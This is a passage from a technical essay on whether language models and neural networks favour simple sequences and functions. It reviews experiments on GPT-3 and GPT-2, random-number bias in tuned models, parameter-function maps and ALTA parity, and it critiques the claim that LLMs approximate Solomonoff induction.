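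The average score fell steadily as complexity rose, which means that probability fell roughly exponentially. The fall was steeper for Davinci, the version with 175 billion parameters, than for the much smaller Ada. A uniform prior would give each digit a probability of 1/10, so every sequence would score 30 × log₂(1/10), or about −100 bits, whatever its complexity.

There are too few of these sequences to force such a decline. At most 36,288 expressions have exactly four operations, and there are 10³⁰ strings of 30 digits, so a model could give all these sequences the same probability.

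Goldblum and colleagues also measured how the score changed with each added digit. Probability fell more slowly than exponentially with length, so later digits were easier to predict than earlier ones, and Davinci improved faster than the smaller models. The total score therefore depends on both the probabilities a model gives the first digits and how quickly it learns a pattern. Modest differences in the probability of each digit add up over 30 digits. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 scores −4.6 bits, and one that gives each a probability of 0.5 scores −30 bits, which makes the whole sequence about 45 million times less probable.

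### Small and repeated numbers

Excluding expressions that divide by zero, only eight different sequences need at most one operation. Three of them repeat a single number forever (1, 2 or 4). A model that copies the previous number would predict those three almost perfectly, even if the length of an expression had no effect on its predictions.

Longer expressions can produce very large numbers. For example, seven multiplications give i⁸, whose first values are 0, 1, 256, 6561, 65536, 390625 and 1679616, and the 30-digit sequence ends partway through the next value. A low score on this sequence may only mean that GPT-3 is bad at arithmetic.

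The scoring method probably adds to the advantage of small numbers. After the first digit of a number, a model has to divide its probability between another digit and a comma. Commas are not scored, so this uncertainty affects the score only when another digit follows. Sequences of one-digit numbers therefore avoid the penalty.

One could separate these effects from a preference for short expressions by comparing sequences that have numbers of the same size and similar Lempel-Ziv counts but different expression lengths. One could also score every sequence with context tree weighting, which does no arithmetic, and check whether expression length still helps to predict GPT-3's probabilities. Neither comparison seems to have been published.

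### Familiar sequences

The simplest sequences in this language include the counting numbers, the even numbers and the squares. GPT-3 may give them high probability because they appear on many web pages and so were common in its training text. A test could use equally short rules with unusual constants, such as 17i + 38, and confirm that the resulting sequences are rare in the training text. For repeating patterns, one could also swap the ten digits according to a fixed random key, which makes the text unfamiliar but adds at most 22 bits to the description of a sequence.

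No one seems to have applied these controls to the GPT-3 experiment, but a related test suggests that familiarity matters. *Where Induction Runs Out* (2026) describes a benchmark built from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Each model was given 20 terms of a sequence, predicted the next three and reported whether it recognised the sequence. Llama's success depended on recognition. Claude correctly continued four of the seven sequences it did not recognise, and GPT-4o did about equally well whether or not it recognised the sequence. Seven sequences is a very small sample, and a model's report that it recognises a sequence may be wrong. The study concludes that how hard such benchmarks appear depends partly on how well known each sequence is.

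The study proposes measuring a sequence's difficulty by the order and degree of the rule that generates it. This measure does not depend on the size of the numbers. Plotting a model's probabilities for only unfamiliar sequences against it would address both this objection and the previous one.

### Spread within a complexity class

The GPT-3 plot shows an average for each level of complexity, which can hide a wide spread. The alternating string 0, 1, 0, 1 takes up to five operations in this language, as does i⁶. Any competent language model soon learns to continue the alternating string, but continuing i⁶ requires multiplying large numbers. Some complex sequences therefore probably have higher probability than many simpler ones.

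Averaging logarithms also gives great weight to the least probable sequences. Suppose a class contains two sequences, with probabilities 2⁻²⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Their average log-probability is −60 bits, but their average probability is about 2⁻²¹. So the average log-probability can fall steeply with complexity even if every class contains some highly probable sequences.

Goldblum and colleagues base their conclusion on average scores. Plotting each sequence's score separately would show how much the classes overlap, and would need no new data.

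### Short formulas and short programs

The expression language has no loops, conditions or memory, so it is not Turing-complete and cannot express every computation. For example, a short program can print the powers of two for ever, but no expression can, because an expression's values grow no faster than some fixed power of i. A sequence with a short expression also has a short program, up to a constant, but one with a long expression, or none, may have a short program too.

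The experiment is therefore evidence about simple formulas. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues more generally that a compressor can favour statistically regular strings without approximating Kolmogorov complexity.

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, used programs instead of formulas. They ran all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions on a tiny Turing-complete machine and calculated the probability of each output, giving shorter programs more weight. They then compared these probabilities with those of current language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

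Of 81 runs with usable probabilities, 78 were further from the short-program weighting than a predictor that chooses at random between 0, 1 and the end of the string. Most of the disagreement was about when strings end, partly because of how the researchers selected the tasks. When only the bits were compared, ignoring where strings end, 69 of 80 runs were still further from the weighting than the random predictor.

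In a second task, the models saw examples of a hidden program's inputs and outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. Their average accuracy was 69% when the weighting identified the answer without any examples, 53% when one example was needed, and between 53% and 58% on harder problems. The models had a small advantage on the simplest problems, but their accuracy did not decline steadily after that.

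Across all errors, 41% repeated one of the example outputs, and this share rose to 70% after eight examples. Only 2.8% of errors were the answer that the short programs favoured most. This does not show that models rarely err towards simplicity, because after four examples the favoured answer was correct 98% of the time, so it could seldom be an error.

The continuation strings were only three to eight bits long. Ozelim and Zenil acknowledge that, for strings this short, the choice of machine could affect the weighting as much as the whole length of the strings' programs does. Their results show that the models' preferences differ from the weighting of one particular machine, but the models could still prefer simplicity by some other standard.

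### Random sequences disappear first

Lotfi and colleagues also used the expression language to study how networks store simple and random sequences. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch on 984 sequences of complexity 4, for 1,000 passes over the data. They separately trained the same kind of network on random sequences, made by drawing numbers uniformly from the set that occurs in the structured ones. Then they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer levels and checked how well each network still predicted its own training data. With coarser rounding, accuracy fell much faster for the network trained on random sequences.

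Description length offers a partial explanation. Identifying one of the four-operation expressions takes at most about 15 bits, while specifying 30 random digits can take nearly 100. The 984 structured sequences need at most about 15,000 bits in total, compared with up to 98,000 for the random ones. A network that reproduces the random sequences must contain more information than one that reproduces the structured ones.

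But the network had far more space than it needed in either case. At one bit per weight, its 124 million weights could hold the random data more than a thousand times over, so the random sequences must have disappeared for some reason other than lack of room. One possibility is that many structured sequences share the same few rules, which survive small errors in the weights, while each random sequence depends on its own precise adjustments.

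Lotfi and colleagues present the contrast as memorisation versus reasoning. Their evidence for reasoning is weak because they measured accuracy only on training data. The structured sequences also contain more small and repeated numbers, which are easier to predict. A better control would use random sequences in which each number occurs as often as it does in the structured data.

Each network learned only one kind of sequence, so the experiment cannot show which kind a single model would give higher probability. It is evidence about model complexity, and suggests that a network trained on simple sequences is easier to compress, which makes the generalisation bounds tighter.

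### Coin flips and random numbers

Asking a model for something random tests which answers it prefers when none is better than another. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open-weight models for a random whole number from 1 to N and calculated the probability of every answer instead of sampling. Fifteen of the models had both a usable base version, trained only to continue text, and a usable instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests.

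Choices became less uniform after tuning in all 15 pairs. For N = 30, the table gives the distance from a uniform choice, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make all 30 numbers equally likely. The largest possible distance is 0.967.

| Model | Base version | Tuned version | Most probable number after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 17 |
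| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 17 |

A thousand independent answers from the base version of OLMo-2-7B would take about 4,865 bits to encode, nearly as many as the 4,907 for fair draws. A thousand from the tuned Gemma-3-4B would take about five bits in total, because almost every answer would be 17.

The sequence of answers is therefore extremely simple, but this does not show that tuned models prefer simple numbers. They almost never chose 1 or N, and at N = 100 they almost never chose multiples of 10, although most people would call those numbers simple. For ranges above 10, no number was the favourite of most models. The complexity of numbers this small depends almost entirely on the choice of programming language. Tuning strongly concentrates a model's choices on one number, whichever it is.

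Sampling settings do not explain the concentration. Discarding the least probable tokens, a common practice, increased the distance from uniform by a median of only 0.035. However, base models saw two worked examples with different answers, which may have encouraged variety, while tuned models saw only the request and the start of a reply.

Results for other random choices depend on the question. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers models that handle images as well as text. Several models gave nearly fair coin flips in one language but nearly always chose the same side in another. For whole numbers from −10 to 10, most favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7. For four-digit PINs, most chose almost uniformly. A model with a general preference for simple outputs should favour PINs such as 0000 and 1234, so this result is evidence against such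 a preference, at least for short strings.

These biases are regular enough that *FLIPS* (2026) uses them as a fingerprint of each model, measuring them with standard randomness tests on sequences the model generates.

Strong models can also produce good random numbers by working through the steps of a pseudo-random generator or by using a software tool, according to *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026). They need a starting value, or seed, and if they aren't given one, they don't take it from the computer's clock unless told to. A long sequence made this way has low Kolmogorov complexity, like the digits of pi, but high complexity as measured by Lempel-Ziv parsing, so a test based on that measure would misjudge these models.

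### Repetition in generated text

Language models sometimes fall into loops, repeating the same phrase again and again. Loops are weaker evidence of a preference for simple sequences than they seem, because their frequency depends heavily on how the software picks each token. For example, a model of a biased coin might give heads a probability of 0.6 on every toss. If the software always picks the more probable side, the output is all heads. If it samples according to the probabilities, about 40 tosses in 100 are tails, and the chance of 100 heads in a row is below 10⁻²², although that string is still more probable than any other single string. Loops can therefore occur when one repetitive sequence has the highest probability, even if repetitive sequences together have almost none.

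If a model matched its training text perfectly, text sampled from it would be as repetitive as the training text. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (Tanaka-Ishii, 2026) compared long stories by four OpenAI models with human-written books of about the same length from Project Gutenberg. Each group had 100 texts. The models wrote each story in 20 parts.

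The method counts repeated blocks of characters. The word "banana" has five blocks of two letters (ba, an, na, an, na), of which three are distinct, so two are repeats. From such counts for every block length m, Tanaka-Ishii estimates S(m), the effective number of different blocks that a text draws on, and fits a curve of the form

$$\log_2 S(m)\propto m^{\beta}$$

In a completely random string, β is 1, because each extra character multiplies the number of possible blocks by the same factor. A lower β means longer blocks add less new material, because the text reuses more of what came before. A second exponent, η, describes how quickly the longest repeated passage grows with the length of the text. It is about 1 for random strings and higher when repeats are longer.

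| Model | Average length (characters) | β, model | β, human texts | η, model | η, human texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35,000 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 111,000 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 347,000 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 601,000 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated itself more than the human writers by both measures. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini reused earlier material less than the human writers did. The newer models wrote longer stories, but this does not explain the difference, because the human values changed little with length. However, individual books varied far more than individual model stories, and the uncertainty in η is large.

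Tanaka-Ishii suggests that people build long texts by returning to established phrases and references, and that current models do this less. The difference may also have other causes, since Project Gutenberg consists mostly of older books, the models wrote in instalments, and all four had been tuned to follow instructions. The measure also detects only exact repetition of characters, so it would count a story that restates the same idea in different words as varied.

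## Whether the preference comes from architecture or from training

GPT-3's preference for simple sequences could come from the design of the network or from its training text, which contains many simple and repetitive sequences. Goldblum and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by testing untrained GPT-2 models, whose weights are random.

### GPT-2 before and after training

Goldblum and colleagues drew a fresh set of random weights, had the resulting network generate one string of ten symbols from a choice of two tokens, and repeated this a million times. Only 1,024 such strings exist, so a uniform source would produce each about 977 times. They scored each string by the length of the shortest block that repeats to form it. Strings with shorter blocks came up more often, and this preference was stronger in trained GPT-2 models.

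Part of the untrained preference may come from each network's bias towards one token. Suppose that each random network gives one of the two tokens a probability of 0.6 at every position, and that half the networks favour each token. Averaged over networks, a string of ten zeros then has a probability of 0.31%, about three times the uniform 0.098%. The alternating string has 0.080%, slightly less than uniform. Strings that repeat a single token become more likely even though no network has a mechanism for repetition.

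Goldblum and colleagues also used the untrained networks to predict the next symbol in a string. Averaged over all 1,024 strings, any prediction method is right exactly half the time, because each beginning is followed equally often by either symbol. The untrained networks were right more than half the time on simple strings, so they must have been right less than half the time on others.

The researchers then generated 100,000 strings of 100 symbols from each model and from a uniform source. The uniform strings had a mean complexity of 98.36.

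| GPT-2 size | Mean complexity, untrained | Mean complexity, trained |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

The mean for uniform strings is below 100 because of chance matches. If the last symbol of a string equals the first, repeating its first 99 symbols is enough to reproduce it. In general, this measure is 100 minus the length of the longest ending that matches the string's beginning. That match averages 1.64 symbols for uniform strings and about 2.00 for untrained GPT-2.

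The difference of 0.36 is tiny, but it is about 40 times its standard error, so it is almost certainly real. The published test statistics imply that individual strings have a standard deviation of about 2, and averaging 100,000 of them from each source reduces the standard error of the difference to about 0.009. With 100 strings from each source, the same difference would be only about 1.3 standard errors, which would not normally count as evidence of a real difference.

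Training has a far larger effect than architecture, but the trained models' average scores are not typical of individual strings. The test statistic for the trained base model implies a standard deviation of about 47, close to the largest possible for a mean of 60.81. The strings must therefore fall into two groups: roughly two in five have a very short repeating block, and most of the rest score about as high as coin flips. For the large model, about half the strings have short blocks.

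A string with a high score isn't necessarily irregular, because changing a single symbol can raise a repetitive string's score to the maximum, as it did for the ten-symbol strings. The untrained models might therefore have preferences that this test misses. In this test, random weights produce a barely detectable preference that is the same at all three sizes, while training produces a strong one that grows with size.

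### Why random weights favour simple functions

The usual explanation for a preference for simplicity in untrained networks is that many more settings of the weights produce a given simple function than a given complicated one. For example, suppose an artificial neuron takes one input x, which is 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if wx + b is positive and 0 otherwise. It can compute four functions: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse the input. If we draw w and b uniformly between −1 and 1, each constant function comes up with probability 3/8 and each of the other two with probability 1/8.

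*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studied the same effect in a small network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one yes/no output. ReLU passes positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so we can write each function as a string of 128 output bits, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) such functions. The network can express almost all of them.

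"Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions" reports an experiment that drew up to ten billion random sets of weights for a neural network and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be below 10⁻¹⁸. But some functions appeared many times, and the r-th most common had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), or about 1.1% for the most common. All the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

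Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate that the probabilities of functions span 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion samples can measure only about ten of those, so the estimate for the rest assumes that the formula also holds for functions too rare to sample. They also found that simpler functions tended to be more probable in an image network with random weights, using the labels it gave to 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and a different measure of complexity.

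This result concerns the complexity of a model, not of the sequences it produces. A very simple model can still generate coin flips, as the two-line program described earlier does, so the parameter-function argument is compatible with untrained GPT-2 producing strings that look almost random.

### A ceiling on the probability of complex outputs

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, give a more general reason to expect simple outputs from random inputs. They consider any computable map f that turns inputs of size n into outputs. A short program that has f and n can run the map on every input and list the outputs with their probabilities, so describing these probabilities adds only a constant c to the earlier inequality between a string's complexity and its probability. Rearranged, the inequality becomes:

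$$P(x)\le 2^{-K(x\mid f,n)+c}$$

This is half of Levin's coding theorem, applied to ordinary computable maps. If f and n have short descriptions themselves, then knowing them hardly helps to describe x, and K(x | f, n) is close to K(x). Dingle and colleagues then replace Kolmogorov complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure K̃ and allow for the map's peculiarities with two constants:

$$P(x)\lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x)-b}$$

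This replacement is an assumption that must be tested on each map. It is expected to hold when the map has a short description, is nonlinear, has many outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and produces few pseudorandom outputs such as the digits of pi. One test used a program that predicts how RNA molecules fold. Random sequences of 55 letters folded into simple shapes far more often than into complex ones, and fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes accounted for more than half of all sequences.

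The formula gives only an upper bound on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most inputs are complex, so such outputs together receive little of the total probability. The bound also doesn't imply that a map favours any outputs, since a map that gives every output the same tiny probability satisfies it too.

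The condition that the map has a short description matters for neural networks. Dingle and colleagues multiplied strings of 32 bits by a fixed 32 by 32 matrix of random plus and minus ones, then set each entry of the product to 0 if it was negative and to 1 otherwise. Some outputs were far more common than others, but the common ones were no simpler. The matrix contains 1,024 random bits and each output only 32, so the matrix determined which outputs were common. When the researchers built each matrix by repeating one row, shifted one place further each time, simple outputs were more common only if that row was simple.

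For an untrained network, we can treat the weights as the input and the architecture as the map. A short program can describe the architecture, so the ceiling applies. After training, the weights (124 million learned numbers in GPT-2 small) are fixed and become part of the map, and the only random input left is the sampling of tokens. The map no longer has a known short description, so the theorem gives no reason to expect simple text from it.

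According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, it is still undetermined which maps favour simplicity in practice. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, from 2025, lists deep neural networks among the systems where researchers have observed this preference.

### Weakening the preference on purpose

In ReLU networks, the preference for simple functions is hard to change, which makes it difficult to tell whether it affects what a network learns. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by using tanh, which squashes each neuron's value into the range from −1 to 1. In a deep tanh network, the preference weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out, so the researchers could vary its strength while keeping the architecture fixed.

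They used the same seven yes/no inputs, with ten layers of 40 neurons, and varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8. At 8, random weights almost always give a complex function, even though each of the simplest functions is still, by their estimate, about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

This is because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity K. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this pattern at a standard deviation of 1. If the probability of each function falls only by a factor of √2 per bit, the total grows by a factor of 32 for every ten bits, and complex functions dominate. At a standard deviation of 8, the simplest functions have a probability of only about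 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ each, so a sample of 100 million networks would probably contain none of them.

The researchers then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. Over 1,000 random starts per target, networks whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 1 typically found functions simpler than the target, while those with a standard deviation of 8 found functions more complex than it. The first group, which had the stronger preference for simple functions, made far fewer test errors when the target was simple. Both groups did badly when the target was very complex.

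Without training any networks, Mingard and colleagues could also predict roughly how complex the learned functions would be. They multiplied the probability that random weights give a function of each complexity by the chance that the best functions of that complexity agree with all the training examples. The predictions matched the main features of the trained networks' results. So in this small system, among the functions that fit the data, training mostly finds each one roughly in proportion to how often random weights produce it.

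The evidence from images is less direct because the researchers could not calculate the predictions for networks of this size. Fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures made more errors on new pictures when their initial weights were more spread out or they had more layers. For MNIST, the researchers also confirmed that more spread-out weights made complex functions more probable before training. They think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from preferences that the training algorithm introduces, beyond the simplicity preference of random weights.

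### Components that raise or lower complexity

The networks that Valle Pérez and colleagues tested all used ReLU. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference for simplicity depends on components like ReLU and is not a general property of neural networks. They gave networks random weights, evaluated each one at a grid of points in a two-dimensional input space, and treated the outputs as a greyscale picture. They counted smooth pictures as simple and pictures with fine, rapidly changing detail as complex. They measured complexity by the frequencies in the picture, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and Lempel-Ziv compression, and the measures largely agreed.

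Random ReLU networks produced smooth pictures at every depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, the pictures became much more complex as the networks got deeper or the weights got larger. One reason is that doubling the weights and biases of a ReLU layer only doubles its output, whereas doubling those of a sine layer makes its output oscillate twice as fast.

| Effect on the complexity of random networks | Components |
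|---|---|
| Lower | ReLU and similar neurons, small weights, layer normalisation, residual connections |
| None | Number of neurons per layer, size of the biases |
| Higher | Other kinds of neuron, large weights, more layers, multiplying internal values together |

Layer normalisation rescales a layer's internal values to a standard size, and residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Transformers have both, along with activation functions similar to ReLU, but they also have attention, which multiplies internal values together. The combined effect of these components on the preference for simple sequences therefore has to be measured.

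Teney and colleagues built a network with no preferred frequency by making its output a sum of sine waves with random strengths, so its pictures look like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it is useless in practice because nothing in it favours one way of filling the gaps between training examples over another. The network has a short description, so Dingle and colleagues' ceiling still applies to it. This is consistent with Teney's result, because the ceiling prevents any complex function from being common but does not require simple ones to be.

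The untrained GPT-2 varied in the same way. For each sequence, the researchers drew new weights, gave the model one random token and generated 100 more, always choosing the most probable token. The standard model's sequences were fairly simple, as measured by average Lempel-Ziv complexity over 1,000 sequences. Changing the activation function to ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh or sine made them more complex. Larger internal values generally raised complexity, and adding layers magnified the differences.

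This preference looks much stronger than the one Goldblum and colleagues found, and the method of choosing tokens probably explains much of the difference. Always taking the most probable token can turn a slight preference into endless repetition, as in the earlier example of the biased coin, whereas sampling does not. The experiment is good evidence that the architecture affects which tokens rank highest, but weak evidence about how much total probability an untrained model gives to simple sequences.

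These differences carry over to trained networks. Teney and colleagues trained small networks to add several whole numbers, take the remainder after division by M, and report whether it was at most M/2. The correct answer changes more often as M gets smaller. ReLU networks learned the rule for M = 10. For M = 7 and M = 4, they could fit the training examples perfectly but did badly on new ones. Some networks with tanh, sine or Gaussian neurons learned all three versions after the researchers adjusted the size of the networks' internal values.

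The starting weights alone do not explain the preference for simplicity. In one experiment, a simplicity-preferring network started from weights that computed a complex function, and training still did not lead to complex solutions. The architecture affects both which functions random weights produce and which ones training finds.

### What language models learn first

Models also learn some patterns before others during training. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (Rende, Gerace and colleagues, 2024) studies whether transformers learn simple statistical patterns before complicated ones. It measures a pattern's complexity by how many tokens the pattern involves at once. In a pattern of order two, one earlier word makes a missing word more or less likely. In a pattern of order three, two words affect the missing word jointly. For example, "not" and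 "good" in a review together suggest a verdict that neither word suggests alone.

To separate the orders, the researchers built copies of a dataset that keep only the patterns up to a chosen order. They used a simplified transformer whose attention weights depend on token positions but not on the tokens themselves, and which applies a squaring function between layers. With n layers, it can represent patterns up to order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so two, four and six layers give orders 3, 9 and 33. They trained these networks on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories, and then used them to rewrite 620 real passages token by token. A passage rewritten at order 3 includes the phrase "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

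They then trained an ordinary four-layer transformer on the real stories, to fill in missing words, and tested it on the copies as it learned:

| Copy of the dataset | Loss on the copy stops improving after about |
|---|---|
| Patterns up to order 3 | 10,000 steps |
| Patterns up to order 9 | 30,000 steps |
| Patterns up to order 33 | still improving at 100,000 steps |

A two-layer GPT-Neo model, trained to predict the next token, behaved similarly. Its loss on the low-order copies levelled off within 500 steps, while its loss on the high-order ones fell throughout training. In a test on artificial data with patterns of order four, a three-layer version of the simplified network paused at the best possible fit of order two, then of order three, before learning the full pattern. Its layers changed in order from last to first.

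The copies may be imperfect, because rewriting can leave traces of the original text. A low order also isn't the same as a short description. With the 10,000-token vocabulary used here, a full table of how strongly each token favours each other token would have 100 million entries. A rule that copies an earlier passage involves many tokens but takes only a few lines of code. The experiment supports a claim about the order of learning but leaves open whether the finished model gives higher probability to simple sequences.

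### Fewer rules or fewer layers

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, found a case where ordinary training did not lead to the simplest program, at least when simplicity is measured by the number of rules a program needs. ALTA is a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into transformer weights, so researchers can write an algorithm and know that a transformer can carry it out.

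The experiment used the parity task, which asks whether a string of bits has an even or odd number of ones. One program reads one position per layer and flips a stored bit at each one. It needs only seven rules but about as many layers as the string has bits. Another program counts all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the count is even. It needs 31 rules for the training strings, which had up to 20 bits, because the lookup needs rules for the different counts.

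The two programs agree on every training string but not on all longer ones. The seven-rule program works at any length, given enough layers. The counting program works on a longer string only if it has no more ones than the training strings, because the program has no rules for larger counts. Shaw and colleagues trained several kinds of transformer on strings of up to 20 bits and tested them on strings of 21 to 40. All of them handled some longer strings but failed when there were more ones than in training, as the counting program does.

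The trained transformers behaved like the program with the fewest layers rather than the one with the fewest rules. This comparison covers only their answers, so they may not work internally as the counting program does. The number of ALTA rules is only one measure of complexity, and another might rank the programs the other way round. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, though, and the shorter program here is the slower one. There is a similar result on SCAN, a test in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. A step-by-step ALTA program solves the whole test using up to 512 layers, but transformers trained in the ordinary way did poorly on its hardest parts, and adding layers did not help.

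Shaw and colleagues also trained part of a transformer to reproduce every intermediate step of the seven-rule parity program, with the compiler supplying the remaining weights. The transformer learned this short program and gave correct answers at every length they tested. The architecture can therefore represent the program and learn it from detailed enough examples, but a transformer trained only on inputs and final answers did not learn it.

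## Whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol of a sequence by considering every program that could have produced the sequence so far, giving more weight to shorter ones. Some researchers argue that language models approximate this method. Others reply that nothing in the models' training makes them do so.

### Prediction with every program at once

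Write M(x) for Solomonoff's version of the universal prior, the probability that the output of a random program begins with x:

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-|p|}$$

Solomonoff induction gives the symbol a probability M(xa)/M(x) of following the sequence x. Every program that matches the data so far adds its weight, 2 to the power minus its length, to the symbol it prints next. A program that prints a wrong symbol contributes nothing to later predictions.

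Here is a toy case with only three programs:

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 8/64 | 00000000… |
| B | 5 bits | 2/64 | 00100100… |
| C | 6 bits | 1/64 | 00110011… |

Suppose the data come from C. All three programs print 0 twice, so the first two predictions are certain and correct. For the third symbol, A prints 0 and has weight 8, while B and C print 1 and have a combined weight of 3, so 0 gets a probability of 8/11. The symbol is 1, which eliminates A. For the fourth symbol, B prints 0 with weight 2 and C prints 1 with weight 1, so 0 gets a probability of 2/3. The symbol is 1 again, which eliminates B, and every later prediction is correct. The predictor's most probable symbol was wrong twice, and its code length for the whole infinite sequence is log₂ 11, about 3.5 bits.

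When a program of N bits generates a binary sequence, there can be at most N wrong guesses, however long the sequence, although some may come very late. Each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the less probable symbol has occurred. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the true program's weight of 2⁻ᴺ.

A source can also be random, like a biased coin. For any computable source μ, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, state Solomonoff's guarantee as

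$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\sum_a\Big(\sqrt{M(a\mid x_{<t})}-\sqrt{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}\Big)^2\le K(\mu)\ln 2$$

The left side adds up the expected distance between predicted and true probabilities over an infinite sequence. The right side is finite, so the errors must approach zero. In the toy case, the distances add up to 1.80, and the bound is 4.16, taking C's complexity as 6 bits.

No program can compute the predictions of Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg discusses a deeper obstacle, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can write a program that runs it on the sequence so far and then prints whichever bit the predictor rated less probable. The resulting sequence is computable, yet the predictor is wrong at every step. Language models are computable predictors, so such a sequence exists for each of them. At best, then, a language model approximates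 Solomonoff induction on only some sequences.

### Training, probabilities and prompts

The comparison with language models involves three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that training, which searches for weights with a low loss, resembles a search for short programs. The second is that the trained model's probabilities for sequences resemble M. The third is that a model follows the simplest rule that fits the examples in its prompt.

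Any of them could be true without the others. A very simple model need not favour simple strings, as the two-line coin-flip program showed. A model trained only on sequences with complicated rules would probably fit complicated rules to its prompts.

*Proof idea*, an online research post, sketches an argument for the claim about training. A transformer that runs repeatedly on its own output can simulate a general-purpose computer with limits on program length, running time and memory. Its weights then act as the program, and Bayesian learning over them becomes a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. The post notes that existing proofs of this kind simplify how attention selects its inputs. A larger gap is that Bayesian learning averages over all settings of the weights, whereas ordinary training follows a path to one. In the parity experiment, that path did not lead to the program with the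 fewest rules.

### Wan and Mei's argument

Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, claim to prove that training approximates the universal prior and that next-token prediction approximates Solomonoff induction. Their argument has six steps:

1. A language model with a fixed random seed is a deterministic program.
2. For any string x, there is a longer program that contains the model, the arithmetic code for x under that model, the number of tokens to decode, and a seed. It prints x and then samples a continuation.
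3. The model is the same for every x, so they build it into the computer. Each program then consists of only the code, the count and the seed.
4. Adding up 2 to the power minus the length over all seeds gives a quantity M̄(x). The sum M(x) already includes every one of these programs, so M̄(x) ≤ M(x).
5. A lower loss means shorter arithmetic codes, so training moves M̄ closer to M.
6. The next-token probabilities that M̄ implies are the model's own, apart from a factor that is the same for every token. The model therefore approximates Solomonoff induction.

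Steps 1, 2 and 4 are sound, but step 3 changes how simplicity is measured, much like switching to a contrived language in which the one-bit program 0 prints 0110100111. On an ordinary computer, every program in the sum would have to include the model, which adds 112 billion bits for Llama 2 7B. The invariance theorem still applies, but its constant is then far larger than the length of any prompt.

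The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth, because a lower bound can rise and still be far below the quantity it bounds. For the first million digits of pi, M is at least 2 to the power of minus a few thousand, but a model that predicts the digits no better than chance contributes about 2 to the power of minus 3.3 million. Training also can't raise M̄ for every string, because a model's probabilities for strings of a given length add up to 1.

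Step 6 holds for any computable predictor, including a program that gives every token the same probability. For that program, the same construction produces an M̄ below M whose predictions are uniform guesses, which do not approximate Solomonoff induction. The conclusion that language models approximate Solomonoff induction therefore depends entirely on the assumption that M̄ is already close to M. According to *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, this assumption is explicit in a later version of Wan and Mei's work.

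Wan and Mei also explain learning from examples in a prompt, and the gains from larger models, as consequences of Solomonoff's guarantee. These explanations are analogies, since the guarantee covers M and applies to the model only under the same assumption. They also report an experiment on classifying spam, emotions and news items, in which prompts worked better with examples the model had been unsure about than with examples it had found easy, and small models gained most. The finding is useful but supports the theory only weakly, because any theory would predict that a model learns little from an example it already classifies with confidence.

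### What the next-token loss rewards

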